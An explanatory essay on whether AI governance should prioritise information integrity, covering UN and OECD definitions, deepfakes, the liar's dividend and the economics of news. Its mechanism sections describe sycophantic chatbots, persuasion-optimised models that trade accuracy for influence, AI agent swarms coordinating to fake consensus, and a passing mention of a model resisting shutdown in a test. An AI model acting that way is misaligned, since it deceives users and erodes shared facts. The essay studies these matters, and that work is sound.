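# Information integrity in AI governance: should protecting shared facts come before other AI harms?

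## What is information integrity, and what would it mean to put it first?

Information integrity means that people can find accurate, reliable and diverse information and can tell where it comes from. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. The two are connected because AI systems now write, rank, summarise and sometimes fabricate what people read and watch.

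Some journalists and researchers hold the information-first view, which is that protecting information should be the main or first task of AI governance. They argue that people who share no facts will not manage to govern anything else, including dangerous AI. The rival frontier-safety view is that governments should first prevent catastrophes that the most capable AI models might cause or help someone to cause. Many people would agree that damage to information is serious but not that preventing it should come first.

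### Two official definitions

Most of the discussion draws on two texts from 2024. The United Nations (2024) published its Global Principles for Information Integrity on 24 June that year. They cover the information ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions, platforms and AI systems that make, check, spread and use information. The UN says this ecosystem has integrity when people can express themselves freely and everyone can get accurate, reliable information, "free from discrimination and hate", in a safe and inclusive setting. The UN's five principles are trust and resilience in society, healthy incentives (largely a matter of how advertising pays for content), public empowerment, independent and plural media, and transparency and research. Its recommendations extend well beyond social media companies. For instance, the UN wants AI developers to let independent researchers audit their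 models, to pay fairly for the journalism they train on, and to build in provenance, a verifiable record of who or what made a piece of content and how it changed.

The second text is from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, whose council adopted it on 17 December 2024. The *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (OECD, 2024) defines information integrity as the result of an environment that promotes access to "accurate, reliable, evidence-based, and plural information sources", exposes people to diverse ideas, and helps them make informed choices and exercise their rights. The OECD (2024) describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that governments who sign up should do their best to carry out. The Global Forum for Media Development (2025), a network of groups that support journalism, called this one the first international soft law on information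 integrity, meaning an agreed norm that is not legally binding.

The most consequential difference between the two definitions is probably how they treat hate. The UN says information should be free from hate and discrimination, so a hateful post damages integrity even if it contains no false claim. The OECD's definition has no such element, although its members separately list online gender-based violence and image-based abuse among the risks that platforms pose. Checking claims against evidence is already hard, and the UN's definition also requires deciding what counts as hateful, which people may disagree about even when they agree on every fact.

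The OECD also includes evidence and a plurality of sources in its definition. The UN makes a similar point outside its definition, saying in the same document that information integrity entails a pluralistic information space. The two differ more on who should act. The UN addresses every country, along with companies, media and civil society. The OECD confines its text to countries with democratic government and freedom of expression, and its members wrote that such policies are "only meaningful and effective in democratic systems". They added that these policies should not give governments greater control over information, and that governments themselves undermine integrity when they create or amplify disinformation.

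Yadav, Wanless and Lai (2026) object in *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* that both bodies' definitions mix the qualities of good information with the benefits that should follow from it. Suppose a country has excellent, varied, well-sourced news, but its citizens keep making badly informed choices because few of them read it. Under the OECD's wording, it is unclear whether that country has information integrity. This ambiguity matters because a government needs to know what it has promised to protect before it can say that protecting it comes first.

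### From false content to the conditions for reliable information

The phrase "information integrity" comes from computing, where information-security specialists used it from the 1970s to mean that records in a closed system, such as a company's database, were accurate, consistent and reliable. Unlike a database, a country's public debate has no owner who can correct it, and Yadav and colleagues point out that it also matters there who makes a correction and how the audience receives it. The phrase entered international politics around 2018, when Latvia's foreign ministry led a roundtable on the subject with former heads of government.

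Information integrity gradually displaced the fight against disinformation. Misinformation is false or misleading information, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive. People fighting disinformation look for individual false stories to label, rebut or take down. International bodies wanted something wider because the word "disinformation" had itself become a political weapon and, in the judgement of Yadav and colleagues, kept attention on threats alone. Removing falsehoods also doesn't supply anything true. If a town's only newspaper has closed, its residents know no more about their council after a platform deletes every false post about it.

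An early attempt to describe the larger problem called it epistemic security ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Seger, Avin and colleagues (October 2020) defined this in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They ran workshops on invented but plausible crises and asked how a democracy could still make timely decisions and act together with those processes under strain. One practical test of epistemic security is therefore whether a society can respond to a pandemic. The Global Forum for Media Development's *Epistemic security* distinguishes the two terms: information integrity concerns the quality of content, and epistemic security the stability of the whole knowledge system. That distinction fits older usage better than the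 texts of 2024, which already include media finances, platform incentives and researchers' access to data under information integrity.

The UN started with a much narrower definition. In *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), a policy brief dated April and launched in June, the Secretary-General defined the term as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information", the three old criteria from computing. The brief named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as the threats, and it warned that many states had already used information integrity as a pretext to restrict reporting and target journalists. Gillwald, Berger and Orembo (2024) remarked in *Mapping the Information Integrity Debate and Informing the Agenda of the G20* that the brief's account explains what information integrity is not, without saying what it is. In September 2023 Canada and the Netherlands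 launched a declaration, with 34 signatories, that treated integrity as a property of the whole information ecosystem. After a worldwide consultation, the UN did the same in its Principles of June 2024.

Information integrity has kept this wider meaning since. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to support independent journalism, media literacy and data access for researchers. The United Nations' *From Principles to Practice* (2025) sorts the risks by what enables them. Some come from technology, such as malicious uses of AI or weak safety measures in product design. Others concern access and distribution, including places without local news, pressure on press freedom, and algorithms that narrow what people see. Only the remaining group, which covers disinformation campaigns, hate speech and harassment, is about harmful content in the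 old sense. In November 2025 countries at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil issued a declaration on information integrity, the first time the subject had been part of UN climate governance.

By 2026 the idea covered a wide range of concerns. In January the British think tank Demos, working with a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, returned to epistemic security with a new set of crisis scenarios. In April the United Nations published *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026), aimed mainly at advertisers. According to The Media Leader's *UN and CAN warn of AI-driven global information integrity crisis*, the UN sees them as unusually well placed to demand transparency from AI companies. In August the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) that the problem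 lies more in data, incentives and infrastructure than in individual falsehoods. He considers a broad UN regime for policing "truth" neither desirable nor realistic, and thinks the UN does better to set standards and build coalitions. Because the concept includes subjects as different as hate speech and advertising contracts, it is open to the complaint that it is too broad to guide anyone.

### The frontier-safety view

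A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who hold the frontier-safety view worry that such models could cause harm on a very large scale, or help someone cause it, by crippling essential services through cyberattacks or assisting in building biological or chemical weapons. They also worry about what specialists call loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or stop an AI system. The argument for dealing with these dangers first rests on their size and permanence, since a society that can recover from a bad election campaign might not recover from an engineered pandemic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) presents much of the scientific evidence. More than 100 experts helped write it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.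 It reviews evidence on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI and does not advocate the frontier-safety view.

The two views differ on what to do first, but people do not divide neatly between them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that safety report, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and one of the best-known advocates of protecting shared facts first. (Shared facts are the factual claims that political opponents still accept.) When the panel released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, the United Nations (2026) led its announcement with the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also raised the possibility of harm to the finances of journalism and other institutions that support information integrity,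 in a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*.

### Three meanings of "priority"

"Information should be the priority" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Putting information integrity first can mean protecting information before attempting anything else. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the researchers behind the 2020 work on epistemic security, argues that even if it were clear how to save the world, a degraded information ecosystem could stop people from doing it. Taken strictly, though, this approach needs a point at which information is secure enough to move on, because the repair of an information ecosystem is never complete and a government that waited for completion would never turn to other problems.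 *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) describes a threshold that could serve this purpose, the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to its crises. But the paper argues only that epistemic security should be *a* priority among global catastrophic risks, which leaves room for others.

Putting information integrity first can also mean giving it the largest share of the money, staff and legislative time that a government spends on AI. This does not follow from the claim that it should be addressed before other harms. Surgeons wash their hands before every operation, but soap is a tiny part of a hospital's budget. Anyone defending the largest share would have to compare the harms, estimate how much an extra million in spending would reduce each of them, and look at what others already spend.

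In the remaining meaning, information integrity is a frame for understanding other AI harms, whatever order people tackle them in. UN officials come close to this when they write in United Nations guidance that information integrity cuts across "virtually every aspect of international and national affairs", and Chesterman wants it embedded in work on health, elections and conflict. One of the Demos scenarios, retold in Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, shows the appeal of this frame. Customers cannot reach their bank records, deepfaked reports multiply, nobody knows which messages to trust, and by evening the financial system is close to collapse. Bad information keeps the panic going, whatever started it. This meaning is the easiest to accept, perhaps too easy, because almost any policy failure involves somebody who lacked good information. But the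 frame fits some harms badly, because an AI system that finds a flaw in hospital software can shut down the wards whatever the public believes.

Neither of the 2024 definitions settles on any of these. The United Nations calls the task "one of the most urgent challenges of our time", but doesn't rank it above the others. The OECD expects governments to take up its measures in different orders, depending on their circumstances. Anyone who cites these texts in support of the information-first view needs a separate argument for why information integrity should come first.

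Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days of hearings for two bills. One would open platform data to independent researchers, and the other would require outside testing of frontier models. The chair schedules the data bill first because she expects many fabricated claims about the testing bill and wants researchers to be able to trace them. The data bill gets two days, and the testing bill gets eight because she thinks it guards against a much larger harm. She also sees no use in describing an AI-assisted attack on the power grid as an information problem. She can consistently accept that information integrity should come first in sequence while rejecting the claims that it matters most and that other AI harms are information problems. A reporter who took the schedule as proof that the committee ranks disinformation above catastrophe would be misreading it.

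## How can AI weaken the facts a society shares?

The case for protecting information first depends partly on how AI could damage it. AI can make genuine evidence easier to dismiss and take income away from the people who gather evidence, in addition to the harm people usually picture, a fake video that millions believe. Most of the six mechanisms below existed in some form before AI, but AI makes them cheaper or faster. Each needs conditions that don't always hold.

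### Fakes that cost less to make than to check

Someone with a generative model and an account to post from can fabricate a news story within minutes, as a fluent article or a realistic clip. These models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, as the United Nations scientific panel explained in its July report. If you replace one person's name with another's in a true sentence, it still reads well but may be false. Checking a fabricated story takes longer, because a reporter may have to find the original footage and call the people in it. Şimşek adds in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that platforms reward reach more than accuracy, so a fabricated story can earn money while checking it only costs money.

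If a false quotation takes a minute to generate and an hour to check, one person can produce 480 of them in an eight-hour day, and checking them all would take sixty working days. A fake that reaches no audience does little harm, so a lot depends on what recommendation systems promote and what users share. One good check can also serve millions of readers, but whoever pays for it captures little of that benefit. A market will therefore supply too few checks, as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. They call it an open question whether AI will eventually help readers detect lies as much as it helps liars hide them, but they presume that the liars are ahead.

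### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains because the existence of convincing fakes makes real evidence easier to deny. For example, a minister who is recorded taking a bribe might claim that AI made the recording. Viewers know that this is possible, and many can't tell by looking whether it is true, so the minister keeps some of the support they would otherwise have lost, even though nobody made a fake.

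The denial can do harm without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers an international criminal trial in which a video shows a commander giving an unlawful order, and the commander claims that someone cloned the audio. Even if the judges reject this claim, it can delay the trial and force both sides into an expensive dispute between experts. People may also doubt real footage when no one has lied about it. According to *Face Deepfakes* (2025), people in Gabon mistook a real but unnatural-looking address by President Ali Bongo for a deepfake, and the suspicion helped to set off a coup attempt.

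### Illustrative example: what a real clip is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose viewers correctly identify 60% of real clips and 60% of fake ones. They see 1,000 clips in a world where 2% are fake, then 1,000 in a world where 40% are.

| | 2% fake | 40% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips judged real | 980 × 0.6 = 588 | 600 × 0.6 = 360 |
| Fake clips judged real | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 |
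| All clips judged real | 596 | 520 |
| Chance that a clip judged real is real | 588 ÷ 596 = 98.7% | 360 ÷ 520 = 69.2% |

Viewers are no worse at telling real clips from fakes in the second world. They still misjudge 400 clips in every 1,000, and each fake still fools 40% of viewers. More fakes get through only because there are more of them. But an honest witness who posts a real clip loses a great deal of credibility, because a viewer who judges it real should now be 69% sure of it instead of almost 99%.

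A verdict of "real" becomes less reliable because fewer clips are real to begin with. Whether 2% or 40% of clips are fake, the verdict multiplies the odds that a clip is real by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. But the starting odds fall from 49 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, so the final odds fall from 73.5 to 1 down to 2.25 to 1. Meanwhile, a verdict of "fake" becomes more reliable. When 2% of clips are fake, viewers judge 404 clips fake and are right about only 12 of them, or 3%. When 40% are fake, they are right about 240 of 480, or half. The growth in fakes therefore makes a guilty minister's claim that a real clip is AI much more plausible.

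*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as this kind of calculation and defines it as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording. In its example, the dividend grows from 1.3% to 30.8%. The result depends on how common the viewer believes fakes are, and that belief can be wrong. Someone who thinks 40% of clips are fake will discount real ones just as heavily whether the true share is 40% or 2%. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines this problem in Sudan, where audiences themselves reject truthful material as fake. Loud warnings about deepfakes could therefore increase the liar's dividend even where deepfakes are rare.

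In the example, viewers judge from the clip alone. A second camera angle, a named witness or a provenance record would raise their accuracy well above 60% and shrink the dividend.

### Synthetic consensus from coordinated agents

People often judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable if the others made up their minds independently. Suppose ten people, each right 60% of the time, independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The chance that they are right is about 98%. If the ten are instead accounts controlled by one operator, they express only one opinion, and the chance falls to 60%.

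Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content that imitates broad agreement where none exists. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a swarm of AI agents could produce it. An operator supplies a goal and a large set of accounts. The agents keep persistent identities and memories, work out which communities might be receptive, and post the same message in different words and tones. They like one another's posts, track which versions do well and produce more of those. A reader then sees apparently unconnected people, perhaps from both political camps, coming to the same view. Older botnets were easier to detect because they posted near-identical text at the same moments, which many detectors look for.

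*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for agents that adapt to feedback and act with some autonomy. This excludes campaigns in which people mostly direct the fake personas themselves, even if AI writes the posts. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, cite a simulated social network in which 500 agents coordinated, unprompted, to promote a political candidate. The simulation doesn't show whether they would have persuaded real people.

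To change opinions, posts from fake accounts have to reach people who are open to persuasion, which Russia's human-run Twitter operation of 2016 mostly failed to do. Platforms can look for improbable coordination between accounts without ruling on whether the posts are true. But platforms have mixed motives, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising, while too many would drive users away. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep the problem tolerable rather than eliminate it.

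### Persuasion tuned in training

Developers can also train a chatbot to change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 56,000 conversations in which a chatbot argued a political position and people reported their opinions before and after. They used these to train a second model to predict how far a given reply would shift the reader's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the average effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

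Nothing in that procedure rewards truth. In the experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Under that instruction, one leading model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. One plausible reason is that a chatbot that has to keep producing supporting facts runs out of true ones.

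To copy this, an operator needs a large record of successful and failed persuasion, and people willing to keep talking. The procedure also added much less, about 0.6 points on average, to commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily. Small models that anyone can download and modify probably pose the greatest threat, because no company can refuse the job.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user whatever the facts. Developers usually create this behavior unintentionally, by training models partly on people's ratings of answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree.

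*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose a woman suspects that crime in her city is rising and asks a chatbot about it. An unbiased assistant would draw its examples from everything that has happened in the city, but a sycophantic one draws them from the cases that would be typical if she were right. She takes them for a fair sample, updates correctly on each, and becomes steadily more certain. Yet the examples contain no information about whether she was right, because her own guess determined which ones she saw. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs end up where they began, so individuals grow more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

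In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. If a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as its next example, it seems to confirm that guess, whereas 2, 8, 14 would disprove it. Among people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and the group's confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and the group's confidence fell by 57 points. The gap is large, although more people in the random group dropped out and a number puzzle has much lower stakes than politics.

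This affects shared facts because users hold different beliefs. If the woman's neighbour believes that crime is falling, he can phrase the question his own way and be as reassured as she was.

A simple instruction can make a chatbot much less sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had simulated users push a chatbot repeatedly towards wrong answers. Its accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. Real users, however, found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, so a company that judges its product by user ratings has a reason to leave the instruction out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found, in a set of experiments, that users clearly preferred validation. But that preference may have a limit, since Naveed and Fain's users did not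 rate openly sycophantic versions above the default. The researchers also detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions.

### AI answers that replace visits to news sites

The remaining mechanism, lost income for news outlets, can do damage even if every AI answer is true. A news outlet pays a reporter to produce a story and earns money when readers visit its site and see advertisements. An AI company copies the story to train a model or answer a question. The reader gets the substance from the chatbot and never visits the site. The outlet has paid for all the reporting but lost some of the income, so it can afford less reporting next year.

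Figures that Şimşek collected from the Reuters Institute and the think tank IPPR suggest that this has started. By December 2025, weekly use of AI search and retrieval tools had doubled within a year to 24% of people, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24. Users were nearly twice as likely to follow a link to the source when Google showed no AI summary. Visits to publishers from search engines are forecast to fall by more than 40% over three years. Referrals from Facebook fell by 43% and those from X by 46% over the previous three years, which is a reason not to blame AI for all of the industry's decline.

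Licensing payments could restore the link between reporting and income. So far, most deals have gone to large publishers with lawyers and bargaining power, so these deals do little for local papers. Outlets that rely on subscriptions or public money are less exposed.

### A formal model of the supply of facts

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet turned this story into a mathematical model. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the model extends a paradox he published with Sanford Grossman in 1980, which holds that nobody would pay to collect information if market prices already reflected all of it.

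In the model, producers publish truths, lies or both, and earn money only from visits. The results depend mainly on three quantities. The first is the share ω of readers who can always spot a lie; the rest never can. The second is the cost of producing a lie, as a fraction θ of the cost of producing a truth. The third is the share λ of reading time that readers spend with AI systems or platforms, which earns producers nothing. Information also goes out of date, so producers must keep replacing it.

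If both kinds of reader value new information equally, the condition for a market without lies is ω + θ > 1. A lie loses the share ω of readers who would see through it and saves the share 1 − θ of the cost, so it pays only when the saving is larger than the loss. If 70% of readers can spot lies and a lie costs 40% as much as a truth, lying gives up 70% of the audience to save 60% of the cost, so nobody does it. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 20% of a truth and the same 70% of readers can still spot lies, the saving rises to 80% and lying pays. With the rate of diminishing returns that the economists use in their graphs, about two-thirds of new content would then be false.

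Their main result is that when intermediaries take a larger share of reading time (λ), producers gather less information, the stock of true information shrinks, and society is worse off. AI also helps people find and use what is already known. This could leave society better or worse off, because each person can use more of the existing stock while the stock itself may be shrinking.

The decline need not be gradual. Reporters build on what others have established, so gathering facts costs more when few are available. If the stock of facts falls below some threshold, reporters no longer replace facts as fast as they go out of date, and the stock runs down to nothing, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. A temporary shock can therefore do permanent damage. Solving the truthful version of their model with the numbers behind their graphs gives a stock about a fifth lower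 when λ rises from 20% to 40%, and collapse is the only outcome once λ passes roughly 50%. They chose those numbers for illustration, so the 50% is not a forecast for any real country.

Today's chatbots make mistakes, which gives readers a reason to keep visiting the original sources. As chatbots become more reliable, that reason weakens, so better AI could speed up the loss of the reporting it depends on. The structure of the AI industry may also matter, because a single dominant company would have some interest in helping its sources survive, whereas competing companies might each leave that to the others.

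The model leaves out subscriptions and reputation, both of which reward honest outlets. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, wants the model to distinguish between readers AI takes away from outlets and readers it sends to them. She also points out that grants and patents support science in ways that have no equivalent in news, and that nobody can tell how large the effects are without realistic values for the main quantities. The model gives good reason to think collapse is possible, but little indication of how likely it is.

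Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* without any lies or advertising. They assume that good decisions combine general knowledge, which everyone can share, with knowledge of one's own situation, and that people acquire both through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own software and can also post the solution for others. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she is better off, but she learns less and posts nothing. People ignore this loss because it falls on others. If people learn much less when they get good advice, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, and the personal advice becomes useless without it.

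Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and on parts of Wikipedia as early signs of a decline in shared knowledge. But fewer posts are weak evidence of that decline, since chatbots may answer some of the missing questions well. The result is also weaker if AI produces new knowledge of its own, because some general knowledge then survives. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that learning declines less in professions with compulsory training, and that good public forums and repositories always help.

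### False belief, distrust and disagreement about sources

These mechanisms do different kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose a video appears to show a crack in a dam above a town.

In one version, the video is fake and residents believe it. Easy fabrication and tailored persuasion typically produce false beliefs like this one. A prompt correction from the dam's engineers can fix it if residents see the correction and trust the engineers.

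In another version, the video is real, but residents shrug because anything could be fake. They have no firm belief about the dam, true or false, so a survey that measured only belief in hoaxes would not detect the problem. This general distrust strengthens the liar's dividend, which in turn adds to the distrust. *Face Deepfakes* cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick in which people trusted news less after seeing a deepfake, even if it had not fully misled them. More debunking may not help these residents, since each debunked fake reminds them that fakes are common. They need a way to confirm that evidence is real, such as a public camera on the dam or an inspector whose past warnings proved right. Some distrust is healthy. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet mention a field experiment in which worry about AI misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted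 outlets.

A town can also split over whether its dam is safe. Half the residents believe the engineers, who say it is sound, and half believe a local radio host who says the engineers are covering something up. Each half trusts its own source and thinks the other half gullible, but nobody is distrustful in general. Sycophantic chatbots could harden this kind of split by agreeing with both sides, and so could AI swarms that tell each community a different story. Another statement from the engineers would persuade only the people who already believe them. An inspection by experts whom both halves helped choose would have a better chance.

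## Why do some argue that shared facts must be protected first?

People who hold the information-first view think a government can hardly regulate an AI danger that half the public denies. Similarly, a town that cannot agree whether its dam has a crack will also struggle to agree on who should pay for repairs. Their four main arguments all give governments a reason to care about information, but that alone doesn't show that information should come before other AI harms.

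### Collective decisions need shared facts

The best-known argument comes from Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Ressa (2021), in *Nobel Lecture*, told her audience in Oslo that "without facts, you can't have truth". Without truth, she went on, there is no trust, and without trust there is no shared reality and no democracy, so it becomes impossible to deal with problems such as climate change or the coronavirus. She called for new institutions like those that countries built after Hiroshima, and said the work "begins by restoring facts". Step by step, her argument is roughly this:

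1. People can trust one another and their institutions only if they share some facts.
2. A democracy can make collective decisions only if its citizens have that trust.
3. Dealing with any large danger, including dangerous AI, takes collective decisions.
4. Technology companies and propagandists are destroying the facts that people share.
5. **So** governments should restore shared facts before they attempt the rest.

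Ressa argues from experience. The Philippine government issued ten warrants for her arrest in less than two years, and a court convicted her of libel over a story that her news site, Rappler, had published before the relevant law existed. Rappler had also exposed a disinformation network that worked for Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son of the country's former dictator.

In 2021 she talked mostly about social media and mentioned generative AI only as the source of some fake profile photographs. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026 she repeated the argument and said that generative AI works the same way, but faster, more cheaply and with more personal targeting. She also said that careful, hedged warnings are quiet and lose to louder messages in a polluted information environment. If AI systems became dangerous, the public might therefore never take in the warning.

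Ressa's own ranking is less clear than her argument suggests. Her three main points at the briefing were that the pace of AI is not slowing, that power is concentrating, and that control is not guaranteed. The last of these is the central fear of the frontier-safety view, but she described poisoned information as the part that keeps her up at night. In *Misinformation now a public safety crisis*, Everingham reports that she told Australia's National Press Club that information integrity should be taken as seriously as food safety or air quality. That would put it level with other public protections rather than ahead of them.

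The word "impossible" also seems too strong. Governments and companies developed and distributed coronavirus vaccines while false cures circulated widely. Ressa's panel, 40 experts from 37 countries, agreed on a report in about a month and a half, and she said differences between nations were not the hardest part. Agreement among experts and officials may be enough for some decisions, such as a technical standard for testing AI models. Ressa's argument is much stronger for measures that need the cooperation of millions of people, such as a lockdown or a new tax.

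### Have democracies ever agreed on the facts?

Some critics deny that democracy needs shared facts. The Day's *Expert casts doubt on post-truth claims* cites the sociologist Dylan Riley, who points out that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought democracy produced truth and did not depend on it. The truth is rarely obvious, so if democracy depended on it, someone would always have to decide what was true. In *Truth isn't the answer to 'fake news'*, Batra is alarmed by AI fakes but treats agreement about facts as democracy's oldest problem, which means there is no golden age of consensus to restore.

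Other critics dispute the link between facts and trust. *Is democracy always about truth?* gives neighbourly feeling, myths and culture as examples of realities that people share without first checking whether they are true. Two neighbours can trust each other with their house keys while disagreeing about how the world began. IAI TV's *Truth won't save democracy* draws on the American philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that people pursue knowledge together only if they already belong to a community with certain ethical commitments. On that view, Ressa has the order backwards, and a government would be wrong to start with facts.

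Democracies have always lived with disagreement, and the most useful reply to that point comes from Arendt (1967). *Truth and Politics* separates facts from the opinions and interpretations that people build on them. In one of its stories, someone asks Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War, what future historians will think about who was to blame for the war. He replies that he doesn't know, but he is certain "they will not say Belgium invaded Germany". People can keep arguing about blame provided they agree on which army crossed the border in August 1914. Arendt could answer that most of the disagreement democracies have lived with was about interpretations, such as who was to blame, rather than basic facts, such as who invaded.

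Arendt thought such basic facts were unusually fragile. Mathematicians could probably work out the theorems of geometry again if every geometry book were burned, but reasoning cannot recover a forgotten event. Knowledge of events depends on witnesses, who may lie, and on documents, which may be forged. Arendt worried about people treating recorded events, such as France's collapse in 1940, as matters of opinion. She also thought that constant lying eventually leads people to believe nothing, rather than to believe the lies. They lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world", like residents who shrug at a real video of a cracked dam.

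Arendt gives good grounds for protecting a core of elementary facts, but many of the facts that divide people over policy lie outside it. *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy* examines disputes in which citizens may share the same values but disagree about a factual assumption behind a policy, and notes that political philosophers have given these disputes almost no attention. The dispute over dangerous AI is often of this type. At the United Nations briefing, Ressa's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that economists who reach different conclusions about AI typically expect the technology to develop differently, and that nobody knows what it will be capable of even six months ahead. A perfect record of the past would establish whether a particular model resisted shutdown in a particular test, but people could still disagree about what the next model will do.

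Arendt also saw a danger in letting truth rule politics. She wrote that, from the viewpoint of politics, truth has "a despotic character", because nobody can bargain with it or vote it down. *Democracy is not a truth machine* uses her distinction to argue that citizens may properly vote on whether to execute murderers but cannot settle facts by voting. Arendt placed her hopes in institutions outside the struggle for power, mainly courts and universities, and thought that a press with a comparable role would need even more careful protection than judges. She also thought that in a world of many independent countries, no government was powerful enough to keep its political fabrications intact for long.

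### Why "necessary" does not mean "first"

Even if Ressa is right that nobody can govern AI without shared facts, that doesn't show that protecting them should come first. Governing AI also requires electricity and public order, and the three can't all come first. A parliament cannot sit through a long blackout, and reporters cannot gather facts if gunmen kill them. In her lecture, Ressa counted 22 journalists and at least 63 lawyers murdered in the Philippines after President Rodrigo Duterte took office in 2016.

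Even if AI policy depends on shared facts, protecting them doesn't necessarily come first. Priority among necessary things depends on which is running short, how much extra effort would improve it, and how much harm that improvement would prevent. AI policy also depends on electricity, but AI regulators leave power stations alone because the supply is usually adequate and other people look after it. To put shared facts first, Ressa would have to show that they are now so scarce that other AI policies will fail until somebody restores them.

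Protecting shared facts also depends on preventing other AI harms. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cut people off from the news, and an engineered pandemic would make it hard to keep newsrooms open. If each kind of protection is necessary for the other, a government cannot use necessity to decide which should come first.

### Damaged knowledge makes other crises worse

Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2020 work on epistemic security, has an argument that avoids much of this difficulty. She doesn't need to claim that a society without shared facts can do nothing, only that it does everything worse:

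1. In any crisis, officials and the public need timely information that they can trust.
2. Damage to the information ecosystem delays that information or discredits it.
3. It therefore makes every other crisis harder to handle.
4. Work that helps with every crisis should come before work that helps with one.
5. **So** protecting information should come first.

In *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), Seger describes several ways that unreliable information can undermine a society's response to a crisis. People who receive conflicting information reach conflicting conclusions and won't act together. If they distrust experts, officials lose their main channel for giving instructions. Before a crisis, officials may miss an emerging threat in the noise, or an enemy may raise a false alarm to distract them from a real threat. Panic can also hurt people when there is no danger. At Oxford Circus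 in London in 2017, two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and Christmas shoppers stampeded.

In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, Seger (2026) makes the case through four fictional crises that 30 experts developed in September 2025. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and a minority community suffers retaliation after being blamed in deepfakes. In another, customers cannot access their bank records. Tech Policy Press explains that this crisis begins when hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks. Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, and the propagandists set off a panic by presenting the thefts as proof of a cover-up. When one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, people take this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

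Parts of this have happened before. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. In July 2024, after an attack in Southport, officials released information late, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity helped set off riots against Muslims and migrants.

Chesterman similarly argues that losing shared facts makes it harder for states to act together on climate, health and conflict. He adds that manipulation can also mislead people about what others think. Suppose 60% of voters support a climate policy, but fake accounts make it look like 30%. Politicians may drop the policy even though no voter has come to believe anything false about the climate.

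I find the claim that bad information makes crises worse hard to dispute.

 

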